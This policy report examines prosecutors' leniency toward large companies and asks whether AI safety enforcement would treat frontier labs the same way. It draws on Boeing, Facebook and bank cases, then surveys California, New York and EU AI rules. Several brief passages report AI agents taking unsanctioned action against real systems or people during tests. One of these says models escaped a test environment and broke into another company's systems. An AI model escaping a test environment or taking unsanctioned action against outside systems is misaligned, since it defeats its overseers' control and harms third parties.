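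Settlements also encourage companies to report themselves. Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, discovered that its Indian subsidiary had paid about $1.5 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks. It reported the bribes, parted with the employees involved and gave up about $4.7 million in profits, and in August 2025 prosecutors declined to charge it. The government might never have learned of the bribes without offering such leniency. The manufacturer MGI International also avoided charges after reporting a customs fraud, but its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty.

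Self-reporting can also give prosecutors false confidence. The law firm Paul, Weiss recounts that the parent of the telecoms company TIGO Guatemala reported possible bribery there in 2015, and that the Justice Department closed its investigation in 2018. The department reopened the case in 2020 after finding new evidence, and learned that the bribery had continued during and after the first investigation, funded partly by drug traffickers' cash. TIGO received a deferred prosecution agreement in 2025 and paid $118 million.

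The New York Review of Books adds some less admirable reasons for settling: prosecutors get a good press release, avoid a courtroom fight with expensive lawyers and escape most supervision by a judge.

### Boeing

Boeing is the closest precedent for a frontier lab, because it makes a complicated product that can kill people and knows far more about that product than its regulator does. Before the 737 MAX could carry passengers, a group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots would need. Two of Boeing's technical pilots misled that group about MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA accepted a computer-based course instead of flight simulator training, and prosecutors estimated that this saved Boeing $243.6 million. Two MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

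In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the government and paid a penalty equal to that saving, the lowest amount in the sentencing guidelines' range. It received no credit for reporting itself and only partial credit for cooperation, because it had hindered the investigation for the first six months. Prosecutors still decided against a monitor, reasoning that the deception was neither widespread nor the work of senior management, and that Boeing had already begun to reform. They charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

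On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with prosecutors ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-flight. Four months later, prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out their reasons, which concern how Boeing built its aircraft. When workers miss an assembly step, someone has to do it later, out of order, which makes defects more likely. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own assessments identified a risk that this could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft, but senior executives gave priority to keeping aircraft moving through the factories. The compliance department took no part in those assessments, so it never considered whether staff might falsify the build records Boeing relied on when it certified to the FAA that an aircraft was safe.

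Boeing did reform in other ways, and prosecutors credited it with "considerable steps", including more independence for its compliance staff and new rules on communicating with regulators. Throughout this period Boeing was due to meet prosecutors every quarter, but they did not declare a breach until after the accident. Because Boeing's reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed to mention the problem or prosecutors failed to act on it.

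In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government might let race influence the choice of monitor. He then scheduled a trial, but in May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement instead.

| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea deal, rejected | 2025 NPA |
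|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New fund for victims' families | $500 million | Judge to set any compensation | $444.5 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor for three years | Compliance consultant for two years |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |

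The 2025 agreement brought Boeing's total fines, including the 2021 penalty, to $487.2 million, the most it could have been fined if convicted. The U.S. Department of Justice calculated that the $455 million for compliance would increase annual spending on the programme by about 75 per cent over what Boeing had planned for 2024. Boeing benefited by avoiding a criminal record and a monitor. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally sides with business, commented that a non-prosecution agreement "is as good as it gets" unless prosecutors decline to bring a case.

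The consultant is weaker than a monitor. Boeing proposes one candidate rather than several, and the department may judge that person only on experience and independence. Boeing may reject any recommendation if it explains why. The consultant must report suspected crimes directly to prosecutors. Although prosecutors had blamed Boeing for failing to extend its anti-fraud controls to the factory, the consultant may check those controls but not the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the agreement leaves to the FAA.

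Reform through a criminal settlement is generally limited to the conduct that was charged. Boeing's crime was deceiving a regulator, so its settlement is meant to make the company honest rather than to make its aircraft safe. After the panel blew out, the FAA acted on production directly, capping the 737 MAX at 38 a month until October 2025. A production cap gives a manufacturer an immediate reason to improve its work, and this one probably did more to change Boeing's factories than three years of compliance reports.

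Some families fought the NPA. Prosecutors replied that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment, and that the families of 110 victims either wanted the case settled before trial or did not oppose the deal, as Fortune reported. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He found no bad faith and concluded that he had no authority to refuse, but wrote that the deal failed to secure the "necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Insurance Journal (2026). A refusal would have achieved little, because the department had bound itself not to prosecute even if he kept the case open.

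The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that Boeing's breach had made the challenge to the 2021 agreement pointless, because that agreement no longer bound anyone. They also held that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the NPA, and that victims cannot use the victims' rights law to appeal the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

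*Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the new fund was about to start paying the families. Each victim's estate is due an equal share, about $1.3 million. The month before, a Chicago jury had awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, Mick Ryan. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, who had led the challenge in the appeals court, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court for the first time.

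### Facebook's two orders

Civil settlements can fail in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so Facebook paid nothing. Under an order that became final in 2012, Facebook promised to stop misleading users, to run a privacy programme and to commission an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

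Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Yet in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2018, Facebook publicly estimated that the data of up to 87 million people was involved.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the first order, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The second order is much stricter. It created a privacy committee on the board, required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, and gave the FTC a veto over the choice of assessor, who may no longer rely mainly on what managers say. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement as too weak, partly because it released Facebook and its executives from other claims. In 2023 the FTC accused the company,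 by then called Meta, of breaking the second order, and proposed to ban it from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta denied the accusation and challenged the FTC in court.

The first order fits the weak version of the prediction well, because a powerful company accepted obligations, chose its own inspector and carried on. The second fits less well, because a $5 billion penalty is hard to dismiss as a routine expense. The FTC could impose that penalty only because the first order existed. An agency that cannot fine a first offence may need a mild settlement before it can reach a severe one.

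### Fewer monitors in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has recently relied more on companies to supervise themselves. In May 2025, its Criminal Division decided to impose a monitor only when it could not expect a company to reform without one. It also told prosecutors to keep most agreements to three years or less, and to review existing ones to see whether they could end early. Gibson Dunn reports that the department ended several monitorships ahead of schedule that year, including two at Glencore, a mining and trading company that had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022.

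The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* counts 39 companies with reporting obligations to that section, which handles many of the largest corporate cases. Six had independent monitors, and the other 33 reported on themselves, as Boeing had done from 2021. Across the department, Gibson Dunn found that 39 per cent of the 2025 settlements for which it had data required either an independent monitor or self-reporting. The share had already fallen from 73 per cent in 2020 to 23 per cent in 2023, before the change of administration.

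Law firms disagree about how many corporate cases the department settled in 2025. Gibson Dunn counts 74, including eight DPAs and six NPAs, while Paul, Weiss counts 34, including three DPAs and five NPAs. Each firm compiles its own list from public records, and most of the difference is in guilty pleas and declinations, of which Gibson Dunn found 60 and Paul, Weiss 26. Gibson Dunn probably found more of the small cases that local US attorneys bring. The firms may also group cases differently. The Fraud Section alone lists four DPAs, one more than Paul, Weiss found in the whole department. But two of those four involved contractors that settled in the same court on the same day, and a firm could reasonably count them as one case.

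Two law firms' tallies lead to different conclusions about 2025. Paul, Weiss sees a slowdown, whereas Gibson Dunn, which counted 83 settlements in 2023 and 104 in 2024, sees no dramatic change. Neither tally includes every corporate conviction, since the courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025.

The outcomes of the Fraud Section's own cases do not neatly match company size. Boeing received a non-prosecution agreement and Kimberly-Clark a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), and the section declined to prosecute Liberty Mutual and a Bank of America subsidiary, so none of these large companies was convicted. But Vistant, a much smaller contractor, also received a DPA and paid only $100,000. The section also indicted three companies, including the voting-machine maker Smartmatic and the online health start-up Done Global. These were its first corporate indictments in more than 15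 years.

By July 2026, 12 companies had pleaded guilty to federal charges that year and at least six had received deferred prosecution agreements, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The Justice Department had declined to charge Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, or any individuals in those three cases, although prosecutors believed that executives or managers had taken part in the wrongdoing.

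## Why do enforcers hold back, and do the reasons apply to frontier labs?

Prosecutors who are lenient with a large company often fear the collateral consequences of a heavier penalty. Werle included that fear in an economic model and found that it can make crime profitable, even for a company that the authorities sometimes catch.

### When a capped fine makes crime pay

Werle starts from the usual rule that a fine must outweigh the gain from a breach, allowing for the chance of escape. Call the gain G, the fine F, and the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach p. On average the breach costs the company p × F in fines, so a company that cares only about money will obey the law if

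p × F ≥ G

If officials will not impose a fine above some penalty cap, C, whatever the company has done, the expected fine cannot exceed p × C, and any breach worth more than that to the company is profitable.

Werle imagines a global bank that has little capital and that the government recently bailed out. Its managers could sell clients a cross-border transaction that helps them evade tax and launder drug money. The bank would earn $500 million and face a 10 per cent chance of prosecution, so the fine would have to be $5 billion to cancel the gain. But the managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the financial system. They therefore put the expected fine at 10 per cent of $2 billion, or $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of $300 million. At the same odds, the bank can expect to profit from any scheme that earns more than $200 million.

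To make the $500 million scheme unprofitable under that cap, the authorities would have to raise the chance of punishment from 10 to 25 per cent. They could also threaten the managers personally, as Werle recommends.

A cap matters most when obeying the law is expensive. If a frontier lab could save $20 million by skipping a safety test, with a 10 per cent chance of punishment, a fine of $200 million would be enough to deter it. If the lab could gain $1 billion by releasing a model before a rival does, the fine would have to be $10 billion. Werle's full model goes further and bases penalties on the harm to society rather than the company's gain, so that the company and its managers bear the full cost of their actions. An AI accident could do far more harm than the lab gained by carelessness, and a cap would then fall even further short.

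Fines on a judgment-proof developer are also capped, in its case by what it can pay. A developer with $5 million could, on paper, profit from any breach worth more than $500,000 if the chance of punishment were 10 per cent. But a fine at the cap would ruin the small developer, whereas Werle's bank would still be financially healthy after paying a fine at its own cap.

Nobody publishes a list of companies with caps. Werle describes whether a company has a cap as a political judgement that officials make case by case, often in private meetings where the company predicts disaster. A company that regularly deals with the government can usually guess their decision in advance.

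### Why such a company may not cooperate

A cap weakens the discount prosecutors offer for cooperation. Suppose prosecutors are already investigating Werle's bank. They will halve the $5 billion fine if it cooperates, and they have an 80 per cent chance of proving their case if it does not.

| | No cap | $2 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| The bank cooperates | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| The bank resists | $4 billion on average | $1.6 billion on average |

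The bank saves $1.5 billion on average by cooperating if there is no cap, but loses $400 million if there is one, because even the discounted fine is above the cap. With the cap, it also has little reason to fund a compliance department that would report crimes to the government. Before an investigation starts, an ordinary company may also prefer to stay silent, because a discounted fine it will certainly pay can cost more on average than a full fine it will probably escape.

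Werle concludes that prosecutors should not take such a company's cooperation at face value. The British bank Standard Chartered signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over sanctions evasion. Two years later prosecutors began to examine whether its internal investigation had left things out. The bank accepted a three-year extension of the agreement and paid nothing more at the time. In April 2019, however, it paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities over further violations, which fits Werle's argument less well.

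The fear of collapse can also make a large company more obedient. When KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms in the world, was negotiating over illegal tax shelters, prosecutors objected that it was paying the legal fees of employees who would not talk to them. KPMG stopped paying, and after signing a deferred prosecution agreement in 2005 it also cut off the employees whom prosecutors had charged. *DPA DOA* (Bourjaily, 2015) recounts that an appeals court described KPMG as being in a "supine position". Werle's result depends on the company being confident that the cap will hold, and KPMG behaved as if prosecutors could still hurt it.

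### Do convictions destroy companies?

Officials who fear that a conviction would destroy a company usually have Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its staff shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors offered a deferred prosecution agreement, but Andersen refused the terms and went to trial. After a jury convicted it in June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission barred it from auditing public companies, and the firm collapsed within about two months. Thousands of people lost their jobs, although only about 5 per cent of the staff were responsible for the Enron misconduct. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury incorrect instructions.

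The Justice Department issued guidance in 2003 encouraging prosecutors to consider settling with companies instead. Garrett knew of only 14 such agreements before 2001, while Bourjaily counts 308 between 2000 and the start of 2015. Most writers attribute much of this growth to Andersen, although the law professor David Uhlmann disputes that the 2003 guidance was a response to it.

Arthur Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence that prosecution destroys companies than is often assumed. Clients and partners were already leaving before the government sought criminal penalties, because companies didn't want Enron's auditor signing their accounts. The conviction then ended Andersen's legal right to audit public companies, which was its main work, and few other businesses could be barred from their main work so completely.

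In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff used Garrett's data on convictions to look for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. The large banks that have pleaded guilty since then have survived too.

But prosecutors chose which companies to convict. They may have settled with the fragile ones and taken pleas only from those that could survive, often after making sure the company would keep its licences and contracts. Markoff's finding therefore does not prove that any company could survive any conviction, but it makes a general assumption that conviction is fatal hard to justify.

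A frontier lab would probably survive a criminal conviction. Unlike an audit firm, it doesn't need an auditor's licence to sell its services, and its models would still work after a fine or a conviction. But it could lose government contracts and cautious customers, and some of its researchers might leave for a rival.

### Dependence on the company

In Werle's terms, officials who depend on a company set a lower cap. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told a Senate committee in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might hurt the national or even the world economy. He later said that no company was too big to jail.

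Home governments made the same argument on behalf of their banks. The British finance minister intervened for HSBC. French leaders, including the president, warned that a heavy penalty on BNP Paribas, which had helped clients evade American sanctions, could restrict lending in France and might force a bailout. BNP still pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $8.9 billion. Werle cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that BNP paid about 30 cents or less for each dollar of illegal transactions, while the Scottish bank RBS had paid $3.13. The lobbying may have reduced BNP's fine, but it did not prevent a conviction, and the fine was still several times larger than the cap in Werle's example.

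Officials can also depend on a company's products or services. In 2006 the Justice Department decided not to suspend KPMG from auditing the department's own accounts. Werle also cites the argument, made in research on military contractors, that the Defense Department had persuaded itself its biggest suppliers were too big to debar.

Frontier labs resemble those suppliers more than they resemble banks. A fine reduces the capital a bank needs for lending, and one bank's losses can bring down others. A lab can pay a fine and keep its service running. Its collapse would hurt the investors, chip-makers and cloud companies that count on its spending, but an ordinary fine would be far too small to cause that. An order to withdraw a model would immediately disrupt everyone who uses it. Others' dependence on a lab should therefore protect it much better against a ban than against a fine.

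In 2026 the Defense Department found it hard to give up a lab's models. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work, including intelligence analysis through a system called Maven. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

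By 10 September, just after the 180 days had passed, the department had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". Michael also said that military users preferred some of the replacements, though he had an interest in presenting the change as a success. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

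So a department that relied entirely on one lab for this work replaced it in about seven months. This is strong evidence against the idea that the government depends too much on the labs whose models it uses to hurt them. But it is not an example of safety enforcement, because nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a safety rule. The quarrel was over restrictions that the company wanted to keep. A customer can also drop a supplier without proving a breach, whereas a regulator would have to prove one before imposing a fine.

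Rivalry with China gives American officials another reason to protect the labs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that the US government treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. France similarly defended BNP, but it was only pleading with the American authorities, whereas the US government is itself one of the main enforcers against the labs. The rivalry argument is strongest against a penalty that halts research at every lab, and weak against a fine on one of several competitors. It did not stop the Defense Department from excluding Anthropic.

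### Unequal resources

Authorities are less likely to punish a breach, even one they know about, when the company can outspend them. The European Union has perhaps the widest powers over frontier labs. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. A frontier lab employs thousands of people and pays its researchers far more than a public body can.

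The number makes the imbalance look worse than it is. Other officials handle the legal side of a case, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The unit also has few labs to supervise. If it divided its staff equally among eight labs, each would have four or five people watching it. But a contested case against one lab could still occupy most of the unit for months.

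Banks have the same advantage over prosecutors. The labs' advantage may be greater, because financial regulators have had decades to hire people who understand banking, while the people who understand frontier models mostly work at the labs.

Officials who are short of staff could pursue small developers, many of which could not raise the $10 million that Abacus spent on its defence, or make an example of a single lab. Their choice depends partly on the law they enforce. The EU unit deals with general-purpose models, so it has few small targets. An American consumer protection agency can pursue any company that deceives its customers, so its jurisdiction covers thousands of small developers.

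### Evidence held by the company

Werle points out that because a company's own lawyers do much of the investigating, managers can confine the inquiry to what the government already knows, and an investigator can miss evidence without lying. Some investigators have done worse. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers $25 million for "improperly altering" a report on a bank at the bank's request. Prosecutors may indict a small company that obstructs an inquiry, but obstruction may add little to the risk a very large company already faces.

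Frontier labs resemble banks in this respect and may be harder to investigate. A payment between banks leaves a record at the other bank that any forensic accountant can read. The evidence about an unreleased model is in the lab's own logs and test results, and a regulator may need the lab's engineers to interpret them.

Outsiders do have some evidence. Anyone can test a model after its release, and some governments run their own tests. Schwab and colleagues note that in ten rounds of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Victims may also have records. Stan describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which could examine the damage itself.

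A lab's control of the evidence therefore protects it most when a breach harms nobody outside the lab. If a lab skips a test or conceals a near miss, there is no victim to complain, yet these are the failures that safety laws most need to catch to prevent accidents.

### Political favour

A friendly government can drop a case. The advocacy group Public Citizen tracked the federal cases that President Trump inherited when he returned to office in January 2025. According to its count, reproduced in beSpacific's *Trump canceled, stopped corporate enforcement in his first year*, the administration cancelled 145 enforcement actions against 153 corporations in that year and froze cases against another 14, for a total of 159 actions against 166 corporations after allowing for overlap. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from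 the group, at least 162 cancelled and 14 halted.

Public Citizen also calculates that at least 18 corporations avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. Two cases account for nearly four-fifths of that. In one, the Securities and Exchange Commission had sought $1.95 billion from the cryptocurrency company Ripple and settled for $125 million. Ripple had given $4.9 million to Trump's inauguration. In the other, prosecutors wanted $660 million in restitution from Trevor Milton, the convicted founder of the lorry-maker Nikola. Milton and his wife had donated to Trump's campaign, and Trump pardoned him.

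These cases look bad, but we cannot tell from the count how common favouritism was. Any new administration drops some of its predecessor's cases, and Public Citizen gives no normal rate to compare against. Many large companies donate to inaugurations, so we would need to know whether donors did better than non-donors facing similar accusations. The figures also partly reflect a general retreat from enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the administration tried to shrink drastically, accounts for 45 of the cancelled or frozen actions.

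Frontier labs can seek favour as banks do. Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But a lab can also lose favour, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump banned Anthropic across the government and that Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic says the supply chain designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. If that is right, the loss exceeds nearly every criminal fine a company has paid in the United States.

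The courts disagree about why the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth had made the designation under two different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its views. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the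 full court to agree.

If Lin is right, the government inflicted heavy losses on a leading lab because it disliked the lab's opinions on safety. Other labs might learn from this to avoid quarrels with the president, which is different from learning to obey safety rules. If the appeals court is right, the exclusion was a defensible purchasing decision and is weak evidence about whether the government favours or disfavours frontier labs.

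### Why labs may be easier to punish than banks

There are only a handful of frontier labs, and the close attention they attract raises p in Werle's formula, which partly offsets the effect of a cap. But the largest banks were also well known, and publicity did more to prompt cases against them than to determine the outcomes.

Customers can also switch between labs more easily than an economy can replace a major bank. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had four large accounting firms left, and KPMG could later argue that four were too few for the government to let one fail. The Pentagon moved its work from Anthropic to models from OpenAI, xAI and others, but each further exclusion would leave fewer alternatives. Switching also doesn't help if every lab has committed the same breach, which is a real possibility. In July 2026, two frontier developers each disclosed that their agents had taken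 unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Finally, no single government can guarantee that a lab won't be punished. An American president can drop a federal case but cannot directly order the European Commission or a state attorney general to do the same. The French government backed BNP, but the bank still pleaded guilty in New York.

Most other governments have little to enforce. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) that have no frontier lab of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required a model's developer to have it evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Leicht considers even the EU's enforcement against frontier labs politically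 fragile, because the US government wants to protect those companies. For now, the independent governments that matter most are the EU and a few American states.

### What each pressure predicts

The four pressures should leave different traces in the record of enforcement.

| Pressure | What to expect if it is strong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the company | Labs pay fines, but nobody makes them withdraw a widely used model | An authority suspends a model that the government or many businesses rely on |
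| Unequal resources | Cases against labs are slow and end in early settlements, while agencies with a free choice of targets pursue small developers | A small agency wins a contested case against a lab |
| Evidence held by the company | Cases follow accidents with outside victims, and hardly any concern skipped tests or hidden incidents | An authority penalises a lab for a breach that only insiders could have seen |
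| Political favour | The same lab fares differently under different administrations, or in Washington and Brussels | Officials treat friendly and hostile labs alike |

Dependence supports only the weak version of the prediction, since the labs would still pay fines. Unequal resources support the strong version wherever officials can pursue small developers instead. If the labs' control of evidence is the main problem, there will be few cases against them. Political favour fits neither version well, because it depends on a company's connections as much as its size. A well-connected small developer could fare better than a frontier lab that has quarrelled with the president.

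## Which developers do AI safety laws cover, and how large are the fines?

The newest American AI safety laws cover very few companies, and enforcers can be lenient only with those. California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

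SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. On Nvidia's H100 chips, rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that much training would cost about $140 million. A start-up that retrains an existing model to read X-rays might spend a few thousand dollars.

Any developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a "large frontier developer". It must then also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A catastrophic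 risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The California Legislature exempted the summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law.

Under SB 53, California can fine only large frontier developers. A company that uses investors' money to train a frontier model and earns less than $500 million still has duties, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring them. Large developers' most demanding duty is to follow their own framework, and how much that requires depends on what each lab chose to promise. It is much easier to catch a lab skipping a named test it committed to run before every release than to catch one breaking a promise of "appropriate" testing.

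New York began with a stricter law, the RAISE Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to JD Supra, it also covered some much cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) states that earlier drafts set fines starting at $10 million, or $30 million for later violations, and that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

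Davis Polk explains that Hochul approved the law on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's. They did so in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and fines a tenth of the original size. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

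| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | About 10²³ for basic duties; more than 10²⁵ for "systemic risk" duties |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million for the main duties and for any fine | More than $500 million for the main duties | None |
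| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish model reports; report incidents | Much the same, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
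| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Can private parties sue under it? | Only whistleblowers who suffer retaliation | No | No right to damages in the Act itself, but consumer bodies can bring collective actions |

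### Small developers are mostly exempt

The strong version of the prediction can hardly come true under the two state laws. California's Attorney General could not fine a ten-person start-up under SB 53, even if it were an easy target. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Perhaps ten companies in the world have both a large enough model and enough revenue to face the main duties.

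The wording leaves some doubt about fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). California counts the original training run together with any later training a developer adds, so a small company that fine-tuned a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer. Its revenue would still be far below the threshold for a fine.

If officials do punish small developers more than the frontier labs, they will probably use general laws, such as those on fraud and product safety, or newer laws on particular uses of AI.

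New York's amendment is better evidence for the weak version. In it, legislators aimed the law at the largest companies but also cut those companies' maximum fines by 90%.

The European rules cover much smaller developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. At the prices above, that much training costs about $140,000, which many start-ups and universities can afford. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation.

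The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million of computing. A systemic risk is one that could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole European market. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are capable enough. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That excludes nearly all small developers who only adapt existing models.

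### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord, which recommends that each company monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, appoint an external auditor to check them, and form an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the companies were already doing some of this.

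The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They are now to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is softer, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

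*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it gave the auditor nothing to review until summer. The Accord has no fines. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception but, as with Facebook, a first offence would probably bring no fine.

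The Accord contains no commitments for small developers. It is also the clearest case of lenient treatment of frontier labs, since the government has asked the companies it worries about most to supervise themselves and has set no penalty if they don't.

### The federal bills

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to two committees. It would create a position in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier AI, and it would sort developers into three tiers.

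| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish model reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, both over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

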